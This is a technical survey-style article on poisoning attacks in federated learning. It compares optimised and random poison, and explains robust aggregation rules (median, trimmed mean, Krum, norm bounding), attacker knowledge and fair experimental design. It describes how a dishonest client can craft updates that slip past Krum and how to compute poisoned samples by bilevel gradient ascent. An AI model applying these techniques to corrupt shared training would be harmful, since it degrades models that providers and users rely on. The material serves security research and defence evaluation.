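# Learned and random poisoning attacks in federated learning: when optimisation does more damage than random corruption

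## How federated training works and where poison enters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term and the basic method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google has since used the technique in its Gboard keyboard, Apple has used it in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank has used it to predict credit risk.

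The server never sees the training data, which protects privacy but also lets a dishonest client corrupt the model without anyone inspecting what it trained on. Researchers call this poisoning. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the finished model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A backdoor attack instead plants a hidden trigger and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Some untargeted attackers compute their poison by optimising a measure of damage, while others draw it at random or follow a simple rule. Whether optimising is worth the extra computation depends on how the server combines what clients send and on what the attacker can see.

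### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the parameters $w_t$, a long list of numbers that fixes how the model turns inputs into predictions. The server chooses a set $S_t$ of clients and sends $w_t$ to each of them. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, then runs stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the error on that batch fastest, steps a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats this for a few passes over its data. It ends with its own version of the parameters, $w_t^k$, and returns the difference $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$. The server combines the differences and moves the shared model:

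$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

$\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round. With $\eta = 1$, the formula gives federated averaging, in which the new model is the average of the clients' models, weighted by the number of examples each client has.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks generally works badly, but federated averaging works because every client in a round starts from the same parameters $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by training two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The shared starting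 point also matters for defence, since honest updates are all departures from it and the server can compare them with each other.

### Clients and their data

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of system. In cross-silo learning, the clients are between 2 and about 100 organisations, such as hospitals, which are almost always online and can take part in every round. In cross-device learning, the clients are up to ten billion phones or other small devices. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and 5% or more of those drop out before finishing. A given phone will probably take part only once. An attacker who controls one hospital can therefore interfere in every round, while an attacker who controls some phones has to wait until the server picks one of them.

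Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's set looks like a random draw from one common pool. Federated data are usually non-IID, because each phone records its owner's habits and some owners produce far more data than others. Someone who types mostly about football and someone who types mostly about contract law will push a shared keyboard model in different directions, even though both are honest. This variation makes an attacker harder to detect, because the server cannot treat an update's distance from the others as proof of dishonesty.

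### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

Poison can enter a round at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples and lets the client's software train on them as usual. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs, or both. An attacker has reason to keep the labels plausible when an engineer can look through a central training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a federated attacker does not have this constraint, because the server cannot see the examples.

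In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly instead of corrupting the training data. This is harder to arrange because it requires control of the client's software as well as its data, but it gives the attacker a far larger set of vectors to choose from. A data poisoner can submit only updates that gradient descent produces from some set of examples. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the function $\max(x, y)$, which returns the larger of two numbers and is a common building block of neural networks. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever examples a data poisoner invents, while a model poisoner can report 50 or minus a million.

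The two routes also differ in timing. A data poisoner typically corrupts the examples once, before training starts, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the effect may fade quickly. A model poisoner can create a new update, based on the current model, each time the server selects one of its clients.

### How the server combines updates

The server's formula for combining updates is its aggregation rule. The mean in the formula above is the usual choice, and it has no protection against dishonest clients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single dishonest client can make any fixed weighted sum equal any vector it chooses. The client subtracts the others' weighted contributions from the vector it wants and sends the remainder, divided by its own weight. Their term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and covers any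 participant that may send arbitrary values, through malice or malfunction. Later work proposed several rules to limit such a participant's influence. Below, $m$ is the number of clients in the round and $c$ is the largest number of dishonest clients the server plans for.

- The coordinate-wise median, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed together with the trimmed mean, handles each parameter separately and takes the middle one of the submitted values.
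- The trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately. The server drops a fixed number of the largest and of the smallest values, at least $c$ at each end, and averages the rest.
- Krum works on whole updates. It scores each one by the sum of squared distances to its $m - c - 2$ nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the lowest score as the result of the round.
- Norm bounding, in the form that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, shrinks any update longer than a threshold down to that threshold and then averages as usual.

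These rules behave differently even in a small example with one parameter and five equally weighted clients. Four honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, whose mean is 1.0. The fifth client is dishonest and wants to lower the parameter. To make the plain mean −3, it has to send 5 × (−3) − 4 = −19. The table shows the results of sending −19 and of sending a much milder value, when the trimmed mean drops one value at each end, Krum is configured for one dishonest client and norm bounding uses a threshold of 2.

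| Rule | Dishonest client sends −19 | Dishonest client sends 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.00 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Norm bounding | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.78 |

A dishonest client can distort the mean just by sending an extreme value. This does no more damage to the median than a moderate value would, since any value below 0.9 gives the same result. Krum discards −19 but selects 0.78 because it lies so close to its two nearest neighbours, and the dishonest client's value becomes the result of the round. To find such a value, an attacker must know, or guess well, what the other clients are about to send.

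Krum compares each update only with its near neighbours because Blanchard and colleagues found that two colluding clients could defeat the simpler rule of adopting the update closest to all the others. One client sends a distant vector that pulls the centre of the whole set away from the honest updates. The other sends an update at that centre, which the rule then adopts.

These rules come with proofs, though the proofs promise less than they may seem to. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, Yin and colleagues showed that the trimmed mean keeps the error in the learned parameters to the order of

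$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the dishonest fraction of clients and $n$ the number of examples each client holds. The first term is the attacker's contribution, and up to constants and logarithmic factors no algorithm can do better. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, objected that such a bound hides its constants: an error a hundred times larger satisfies the same formula, and a user of the model would certainly notice it. Both Yin's and Blanchard's analyses also assume that honest clients draw their data from one distribution, which federated clients rarely do.

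Robust aggregation can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, spread unevenly over 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy with the mean, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, 84.2% with the median, and only 46.9% with Krum, which keeps just one update. Multi-Krum, a variant that selects several updates in turn and averages them, reached 86.2%. Practitioners preferred Multi-Krum for years without a proof that it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning* and tightened the known bounds for Krum.

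### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows nothing about the model or the other clients can still send noise or scramble their own data. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, includes one such attack, in which each dishonest client submits a vector of Gaussian random numbers.

An attacker that knows only about the clients it controls, a setting Fang and colleagues call partial knowledge, can still estimate what the other clients are sending. It can train honestly on its own clients' clean data and treat the resulting updates as a sample of everyone else's. The estimate is good when clients are similar and the attacker controls many of them, and poor when the data are strongly non-IID.

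An attacker with full knowledge sees every honest client's data and update before choosing its own update. Blanchard and colleagues assume full knowledge because they want a guarantee that holds in the worst case. Fang and colleagues regard it as unrealistic in a system designed to keep data separate, and use it to estimate an upper limit on the damage. Full-knowledge results are therefore best compared with each other, and are weak evidence of what an attacker who controls only a few phones could do.

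The attacker may also know the aggregation rule, because a provider can publish it to earn trust. If the rule is not published, the attacker can guess one and craft updates against it. Fang and colleagues found that these updates transfer to other rules with varying success.

Researchers disagree about whether a typical attacker sees the current model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, assume that attackers generally have access to some version of it, because the server sends the model to participants for training. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish between receiving a model and being able to read it. They say that a phone keeps the copy in training separate from the copy that serves the user, so a data poisoner, who only feeds the phone bad data, sees neither the parameters nor the outputs of the copy in training. A model poisoner,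 who has broken into the device, sees the model whenever the server selects one of the poisoner's clients. Their position is the more careful one, and it matters for learned data poisoning because an attacker needs some view of the model to compute how a change in the data will alter it.

### Measuring the damage

For classification, the usual measure is the error rate: the percentage of test examples to which the model gives the wrong label. For regression, where the model predicts a number such as a symptom score, it is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

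$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

with $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $y_i$ the true value for test example $i$. RMSE has the units of the quantity predicted and gives extra weight to large misses. It has no upper limit, whereas an error rate stops at 100%, so the two do not belong in one average.

Neither figure alone measures the damage an attack does, because every model makes some errors anyway. Added damage is the error under attack minus the error without the attack, with everything else held fixed, including the aggregation rule. Given the Krum figures above, comparing an attacked Krum model with an unattacked mean model would wrongly attribute to the attack about 40 points of accuracy loss caused by Krum itself.

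In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020) include a task that detects land mines from radar images collected in 29 regions, each of which acts as a client. The error rate was 5.68% without an attack, 5.98% with randomly chosen poison in the target clients, and 13.65% with optimised poison. Random poison therefore added about 0.3 percentage points of error, and optimised poison added 7.97. The error rate under the optimised attack was 2.3 times the rate under the random one, but the added error was about 27 times as large. That second ratio is unreliable because the standard error on the random result, 0.36 points, is larger than the effect itself. A slightly different set of runs could have doubled the ratio or made it meaningless. The gap of 7.67 points between the two attacks is the safer figure.

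Researchers disagree about how large a drop in performance must be before it matters. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* treats untargeted attacks as easier to detect because they lower performance on the main task. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a provider often has no reliable benchmark for what its model should achieve. If the model could have reached 85% but an attacker holds it to 80%, the provider may assume that 80% is the best it can do. Both can be right, since a collapse is obvious but a loss of a few points may be attributed to the difficulty of the task. Small amounts of added damage therefore deserve attention, provided they exceed the variation between runs.

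The central question is whether computed poison does more damage than randomly drawn poison when both attacks have the same budget. The budget consists of the clients the attacker controls, the number of samples it injects, the size of the corruption, the rounds it attacks and the information it holds. Sun and colleagues kept most of these equal. Their random and optimised attacks used the same scheme for choosing clients, and each attacked client received injected samples equal to 20% of its clean data. Information is harder to equalise, because the optimised attack used the loss on the target clients' data and the learned relationships between clients, and random selection needs neither. Part of any advantage for a learned attack may therefore come from what the attacker knew.

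## What counts as random corruption, and why it usually does little

Researchers call several different attacks "random". Some draw training examples at random, and others draw whole model updates. These updates range from near copies of honest ones to noise large enough to wreck the model in one round. A learned attack may do much more damage than one random attack and less than another, so the result of a comparison depends on what the random attacker drew and how large it was.

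| Baseline | What the attacker draws at random | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Extra training examples | The client's own examples and its normal training |
| Random labels | New labels for existing examples | The inputs and normal training |
| Fitted Gaussian | Each parameter of the update, from a bell curve matched to honest clients | The average and spread of honest updates |
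| Noise on the client's own update | A vector added after honest training | The honest update underneath |
| Large noise | The whole update, at any size | Nothing |

### Random data

Sun and colleagues' random attack injects "randomly chosen" samples, but they do not specify the samples' distribution or size. Their learned attack also starts from random samples. It then moves the features step by step in the direction that raises the target clients' loss, keeps the labels fixed, and shrinks any sample that exceeds a set length. If both attacks draw from the same distribution, the random attack is the learned attack before its first step, so comparing the two is a good test of what the optimisation adds.

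The missing information about size weakens that test. Sun and colleagues trained linear models, and with a squared-error loss, a sample with features $x$ and label $y$ contributes the gradient $2(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. Doubling $x$ can therefore roughly quadruple the gradient. If the optimisation lengthened its samples to the limit while the random ones stayed short, some of the learned attack's advantage came from length alone, and longer random samples would have had it too.

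Random labels are easy to confuse with label flipping, which follows a fixed rule in Fang and colleagues. With $L$ classes numbered from 0, label $l$ becomes $L - l - 1$, so among ten digits every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 becomes an 8. Suppose all clients hold similar data and 20% of them flip their labels this way. Then 80% of the images of a given digit carry the correct label and the other 20% all carry the same wrong one. If those clients instead draw each label uniformly from the ten digits, 82% of the images carry the correct label and each wrong label appears on only 2%.

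Random labelling divides its errors among all the wrong classes, so the correct label can remain the most common even when most labels are random. With ten classes and 90% of labels random, about 19% of the examples in a class still have the correct label, while each wrong label appears on about 9%. A model that learns to predict the most common label would still be right. Flipping a class's labels to the same wrong label would make that label the most common once it affected more than half the data. Random labels can still slow training, and they do more harm when the dishonest clients hold most of the examples of some class.

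### Random updates

The fitted Gaussian comes from Fang and colleagues. For each parameter, they estimate a mean and a standard deviation from the models that all clients would have sent without an attack, and each dishonest client then submits a draw from that distribution. The attacker has full knowledge of the round but does not use it to cause damage. In their default set-up, with 20 dishonest clients out of 100, the average of 80 honest values and 20 such draws has the same expected value as the average of 100 honest ones, and about the same variance. The model mainly loses what it would have learned from the 20 clients.

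Such an update differs slightly from an honest one because drawing each parameter separately ignores the dependencies between them. Averaging hides most of the difference. Fang and colleagues built the attack to show that random crafting cannot defeat robust aggregation, and it rarely changed their error rates by more than three percentage points. Their result is good evidence that lookalike updates are harmless, but it doesn't show whether an optimised update would do more damage than noise of a more harmful size.

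A client can add noise to its own update without knowing anything about the other clients. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, class this as a blind attack, along with reversing the sign of every parameter. Noise makes the update longer, while sign reversal keeps its length but reverses its direction, pushing the model the opposite way from honest training. Sign reversal is therefore a simple heuristic, not random corruption.

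Adding random noise to an update leaves the honest contribution intact, because in a model with many parameters a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given update. Noise three times as long as the update therefore gives a total about $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.2$ times as long as the original. If 20 of 100 clients add such noise independently, the noise left in the average is about $3\sqrt{20}/100 \approx 0.13$ times as long as one honest update.

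Some systems even require honest clients to add noise. Under local differential privacy, each client randomises what it sends so that nobody can infer individual records from it. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a digit recogniser trained with 20 clients, all of which added this noise, had an error rate of 5.24% without an attack.

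Under a plain mean, a single client can ruin the model by sending noise with a large enough norm, whatever its direction. Such an update is easy to detect, though, and norm bounding removes most of its effect. The term "Byzantine" covers this kind of noise as well as samples from a fitted Gaussian and carefully optimised vectors.

### Why a random direction is weak

Suppose an attacker adds a vector $u$ of length $\delta$ to the model's $d$ parameters. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest and whose length $\lVert g \rVert$ is the slope in that direction. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the slope itself changes. For a small step, the loss changes by about

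$$g \cdot u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top} H u$$

When $\delta$ is small and $g$ is not close to zero, the first term dominates. To first order, an attacker who points $u$ along the gradient raises the loss by $\delta \lVert g \rVert$, the most that any vector of that length can achieve.

Now let the attacker choose the direction at random, with every direction equally likely. Only the part of $u$ that lies along $g$ affects the first term. A direction and its opposite are equally likely, so the average effect is zero and half of all draws reduce the loss. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and no component is special, so each squared component averages $1/d$. The part along $g$ therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the first-order change in the loss has a standard deviation of

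$$\frac{\delta \lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With several dishonest clients, the random attack loses a second time. If $c$ clients all send the aligned vector, their updates add up to a vector of length $c\delta$. Independent random vectors partly cancel. The squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths plus cross terms that average zero, which gives $c\delta^2$, so the typical length is $\sqrt{c}\,\delta$. The server divides both sums by the number of clients, which leaves their ratio unchanged:

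$$\frac{c\,\delta \lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{c}\,\delta \lVert g \rVert / \sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{cd}$$

Suppose a small model has $d = 10{,}000$ parameters, $c = 20$ of its 100 clients are dishonest, and $\delta$ and $\lVert g \rVert$ are both 1. The aligned attack raises the loss by 0.2 in one round, while the random attack typically changes it by about 0.00045, in either direction. The ratio is $\sqrt{200{,}000}$, or about 447. A factor of 100 comes from the number of parameters, and a factor of about 4.5 arises because the clients in the random attack don't coordinate.

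The clients can recover the smaller factor without any optimisation by all sending the same random vector. Their updates then add up fully, and the aligned attack is only 100 times as strong as theirs. Random vectors drawn anew each round cancel just as vectors drawn separately by each client do, so an attacker also gains by keeping the same direction from round to round.

### Where the estimate breaks down

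The figure of 447 holds when steps are small, the aggregation rule is plain averaging, and the model's loss still has a clear slope. Outside those conditions, the advantage can be much smaller or have a different cause.

Near the end of training the gradient may be close to zero, and the curvature term then accounts for most of the change in loss. The eigenvalues of $H$ measure the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and their sum is the trace, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$. A random vector of length $\delta$ favours none of these directions, so it raises the loss on average by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 \operatorname{tr}(H)/d$, where $\operatorname{tr}(H)/d$ is the average eigenvalue. The most damaging vector of the same length points along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, and raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 \lambda_{\max}$.

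If a model has 10,000 parameters, with one eigenvalue of 100 and all the others 0.01, the average eigenvalue is about 0.02. A random step of length 1 then adds about 0.01 to the loss, while a step of the same length in the most curved direction adds 50, or 5,000 times as much. If every eigenvalue were 0.02, a step in any direction would add 0.01, and searching for the best direction would gain nothing. How much optimisation helps at this stage therefore depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread, not just on the number of parameters.

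Curvature also explains why large noise is destructive. Its effect on the loss grows with the square of the step's length, and this effect does not average out to zero where the average curvature is positive. In the first of these two models, a random step of length 10 adds about 1 to the loss and a step of length 100 adds about 100, as long as the approximation holds.

The measured ratio can fall far below the theoretical one. Wang and colleagues let 2 of 20 clients attack the digit recogniser, with no robust aggregation. Random updates raised the error rate from 5.24% to 30.94%. A simple learned attack, in which the dishonest clients train to increase the loss, raised the error rate to 84.70%. The learned attack added about three times as much error as the random one, whereas the first-order formula gives a ratio of 141 for two clients even if the model has only 10,000 parameters.

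The ratio may be small partly because of the size of the random vector. Wang and colleagues set its length to 50 times the largest total gradient length in the learned attack, but their formula for the upload then shortens it to a fixed limit, so it is unclear how large the noise was when it reached the server. Another reason is that error rates have a ceiling. A ten-class model that guesses is wrong about 90% of the time, so an attack that has already reduced the model to guessing can do little more to raise the error rate. The formula for the loss also describes only a single step, while these figures come from 100 rounds of training in which honest clients kept correcting the model.

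Filtering can make the estimate too high or too low. If the server discards an aligned update because it stands out, that update has no effect, while a less conspicuous random one may get through. The argument that random directions have small effects also applies only to random updates, not to random training samples. Gradient descent turns those samples into an update whose direction depends on the model and the data. Because that direction is not random in parameter space, the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is a poor guide to how much harm the samples do.

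### Searching among random draws

The closest published analysis to this argument concerns attacks that alter an image given to a trained model, not the model itself. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how long a change to an image must be before the classifier gives it a different label. They proved that, for a linear classifier, noise in a random direction must be longer than the shortest successful change by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is now the number of values in the image. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundaries between classes are nearly flat. For the photographs in their illustration, the factor is about 400, which is why the random noise is plainly visible and the shortest successful change is not.

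Fawzi and colleagues also studied a partly random attacker, who receives $q$ random directions and may combine them in the most harmful way. The change then needs to be only about $\sqrt{d/q}$ times as long as the shortest one that works, which is a factor of 10 when $q$ is 1% of the $d$ dimensions. They tested this on four image classifiers, averaging over 1,000 images for each, with $q$ ranging from $d$ down to $d/100$. The average length was always within 10% of the prediction.

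The geometry carries over to model updates because the projection of a random vector onto a fixed direction follows the same law in any space. The rest of the result does not carry over, because the flatness condition describes the boundaries between classes around an image, not the curvature of the training loss. A change to a test image is also final, whereas honest clients can partly repair a poisoned model in the next round.

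The same geometry limits what an attacker can gain by drawing many random updates and sending only the best. With 10,000 parameters, a typical draw has about 1% of the first-order effect of the aligned vector, and half the draws help the model. The best of 1,000 draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations out, so it has about 3.2% of the aligned effect. The best of a million has only about 4.9%. An attacker who instead combines 1,000 random directions, as in the analysis of Fawzi and colleagues, reaches $\sqrt{1{,}000/10{,}000}$, or about 32%.

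The most damaging of many random draws is a stronger baseline than the average draw. The attacker can discard updates that would improve the model and benefit from lucky draws, whose effect is hidden by an average over runs. But finding the most damaging draw requires the attacker to measure the damage each one would do, which makes the search a crude form of optimisation and a useful intermediate test. If a learned attack beats a single random draw but only equals the best of 1,000, its advantage comes from measuring damage, and gradients add little. The attacker must choose the draw using its own data before sending anything. Picking the worst of 1,000 finished training runs by their test error would give it hindsight that no real attacker has.

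### What a fair comparison must equalise

Weak comparisons are common in this field. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks, such as Gaussian noise or flipped labels, which earlier work had shown to perform poorly. A defence tested this way looks stronger than it is. Khan and colleagues note that the flaws they list can also affect papers on attacks. A learned attack likewise looks stronger than it is when it is compared only with a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues add that most studies test attacks in isolation and under inconsistent configurations, so readers cannot safely compare a learned attack's result in one paper with a random attack's result in another.

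A fair comparison of learned and random attacks should give both the same dishonest clients, taking part in the same rounds. Many experiments place a fixed number of dishonest clients in every round. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate what this would require if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random. To be 99% sure of having at least four dishonest clients in a round, the attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100. The chance that the server picks a particular client in five given consecutive rounds is 1 in 100,000. Random selection therefore weakens a learned attack that needs several clients at once, or several rounds in a row, more than one that works with a single client in a single round.

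In data poisoning, the learned and random attacks should inject the same number of samples, and the samples should be the same length. In model poisoning, their updates should have the same length, preferably in each layer as well as overall, because some defences, such as that of Abed and colleagues, check each layer separately. One simple control is to shuffle the learned update's values within each layer, which changes only its direction and leaves its length and set of values the same.

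Comparing updates of equal length tests whether the learned direction does more damage than a random one. An attacker may care more about which attack does the most damage before the server notices, and a fair test of that uses each attack's best length under the same limit. Chen and colleagues point out that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. On those platforms, the server can see an oversized update and reject it.

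The attackers' knowledge should match too. A random attacker does not always have less, since drawing from a fitted Gaussian requires every client's model. Wang and colleagues' random attack uses no information about the model or the data, while their strongest learned attacks also use the total number of clients and the number of dishonest ones. Giving a random attacker the same information would not help much unless the attacker could use it, for instance to choose a length or to select among draws. It is better to run the learned attack at several levels of knowledge and see how much of its advantage remains at the lowest.

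Learned attacks also need time to gather information and optimise. Chen and colleagues observe that an attacker who waits to see the honest updates has to wait for the slowest client, and may then miss the deadline for its own upload. Drawing a random vector takes almost no time. An experiment that ignores deadlines lets the learned attack take part in rounds it might have missed in a real system.

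Wang and colleagues compared four learned attacks against robust aggregation before choosing one to use further, and researchers should tune a random attack with the same care by searching over lengths and distributions. Both attacks also need enough repetitions, with a new random draw each time, because a single draw may be unusually harmful or mild. Chen and colleagues found that attacks were unstable under practical conditions. They recommend measuring damage throughout training, because an attack can look strong in the final round after doing little in earlier ones.

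## How a learned data-poisoning attack computes its samples

To optimise a poisoned training sample, an attacker must work out how changing the sample would change the finished model. That model exists only after training, so the attack contains one optimisation inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses samples that make the model's errors large. In the inner problem, the victim trains on clean and poisoned data together and makes the training error small. Researchers call the pair a bilevel problem:

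$$\max_{P}\; F\big(w(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w(P) = \arg\min_{w}\, G(w, P)$$

$P$ is the set of injected samples, $G$ is the training loss on the clean data and $P$, and $w(P)$ is the resulting model. $F$ is that model's loss on the examples the attacker wants it to get wrong.

There is usually no formula for $w(P)$, but the attacker can still find out which way to move a sample. Training ends where the slope of $G$ with respect to $w$ is zero. If the attacker then moves one sample $x$ slightly, the parameters must shift until the slope is zero again. Differentiating that condition gives the shift, and the chain rule converts it into a change in the attacker's objective:

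$$\frac{dw}{dx} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial w\,\partial x}, \qquad \frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\,\frac{dw}{dx}$$

The attacker uses gradient ascent, repeatedly moving $x$ a little in the direction that raises $F$ and retraining the model. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, call the gradient of $F$ the hypergradient. They note that computing it exactly can be impossible or take a great deal of computation, because it requires a fully trained model and solving a linear system with one unknown per parameter. Most practical attacks therefore approximate it.

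### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model predicts $wx$ and trains by least squares on ten clean points, all with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. It learns $w = 1$ and makes no errors. An attacker now adds two points with the label −1 and a shared feature $x$, which can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The fitted parameter and the loss on a clean point become

$$w = \frac{10 - 2x}{10 + 2x^2}, \qquad (w-1)^2 = \left(\frac{x(1+x)}{5+x^2}\right)^2$$

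If the attacker starts at $x = 0.5$, the model learns $w = 0.857$ and the clean loss is 0.020. At that point $dw/dx = -0.354$, so the loss has slope $2 \times (-0.143) \times (-0.354) = 0.101$. This is positive, so the attacker increases $x$. The slope stays positive up to the limit at $x = 2$, where $w$ has fallen to 1/3 and the loss has risen to 0.444.

From other starting points, small steps uphill lead to much worse results for the attacker.

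| Starting value of $x$ | Where the ascent ends | Clean loss there | Share of uniform random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 2 | 0.444 | 1/2 |
| Between −1 and 0 | −0.48 | 0.002 | 1/4 |
| Below −1 | −2 | 0.049 | 1/4 |

The poison does no damage at $x = 0$, where the prediction is zero for any $w$, or at $x = -1$, where $w = 1$ predicts the label −1 exactly. These two values divide the range into three intervals, each with its own peak in damage. An attacker who only makes small changes that increase the damage cannot cross from one interval to another. Each peak is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves on it, although a distant value may do far more damage.

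An attacker who draws $x$ uniformly from the range causes an average loss of 0.080. Ascending from such a draw causes an average loss of 0.235, about three times as much. The ascent never ends at a value that does less damage than its starting point, but an independent random draw does more damage than the ascended value about 24% of the time.

Restarting solves most of this problem. With five random starts, the chance that at least one lies above 0 is 31/32, and the attacker can keep the best result. Without any ascent, the best of five random draws averages about 0.24, roughly what a single ascent achieves. Random search does this well only because the attacker has just one number to choose.

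### From support vector machines to related tasks

Gradient ascent on training samples goes back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Biggio and colleagues copied a random example from one class, gave it the other class's label and moved its features step by step to raise the loss on a separate validation set. They kept the label fixed and retrained the machine after each step.

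Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they chose as examples, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The ascent began with a randomly chosen mislabelled image, so the error at the first iteration measures the effect of a random label flip alone. They report that the final error was significantly higher. However, they found high variance when they repeated the attack with more poisoned images and new random training sets.

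Their tests on artificial data showed the same behaviour as the one-parameter example. With a linear model, the ascent ended in a corner of the permitted region, because the loss kept rising as the poisoned point moved further away. The starting point also mattered. If the model already classifies a poisoned point correctly and the point lies outside the margin, it has no influence on the boundary, so its gradient is zero and the ascent stops. For this reason, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) repeats the advice to start well inside the margin.

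Zhao, An and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, extended the method to models that learn several related tasks together. Their algorithm, PATOM, can damage one task by injecting samples into another. A direct attack poisons the target tasks, an indirect attack poisons only other tasks, and a hybrid attack does both. The indirect attack is useful to an attacker who cannot change a particular user's data but can open new accounts and submit any data through them.

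PATOM's direct and indirect attacks both did more damage than random samples injected into the same tasks. When the injected data equalled 30% of the clean data, a direct attack raised the error of a model of a robot arm by about 50%. For some choices of tasks, however, random samples injected directly did more damage than optimised samples injected indirectly, while for others they did less. On handwritten digits, the indirect attack had almost no effect. Zhao, An and colleagues attribute this to each digit task being easy to learn from its own data, so that its model depends little on the other tasks.

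Sun and colleagues brought this formulation to federated learning, replacing the tasks with clients. Other work, including *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), applied the bilevel approach to neural networks. The 2025 survey of data poisoning by Zhao and colleagues still lists bilevel optimisation as one of six families of poisoning algorithms, which also include label flipping and generative models.

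### Clients with separate but related models

Sun and colleagues attack a form of federated learning that Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, designed for clients with very different data. Instead of sharing one model, each of the $m$ clients has its own linear model $w_\ell$, and a matrix $\Omega$ records how the clients are related. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, training solves

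$$\min_{W,\Omega}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell}\mathcal{L}_\ell\big(w_\ell^{\top}x_\ell^{i},\,y_\ell^{i}\big) + \lambda_1 \operatorname{tr}\big(W\Omega W^{\top}\big) + \lambda_2\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the clients' models. The first term is the loss of each client on its own examples, and the last keeps all the parameters small. The middle term adds up $\Omega(s,t)\,w_s \cdot w_t$ over all pairs of clients, which is how information passes between them. If there are two clients and $\Omega$ has 0.5 on its diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, the middle term is $\lambda_1$ times half the squared distance between $w_1$ and $w_2$, so training pulls the two models towards each other.

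Training alternates between clients improving their models on their own data while $\Omega$ is fixed, and the server updating $\Omega$ while $W$ is fixed, which it can do without seeing any data. Smith and colleagues' method, MOCHA, uses dual variables in the client step. Each training example has one dual variable, a weight that measures how strongly the example influences the model. A client sends the server only the change in the weighted sum of its examples, rather than the examples themselves.

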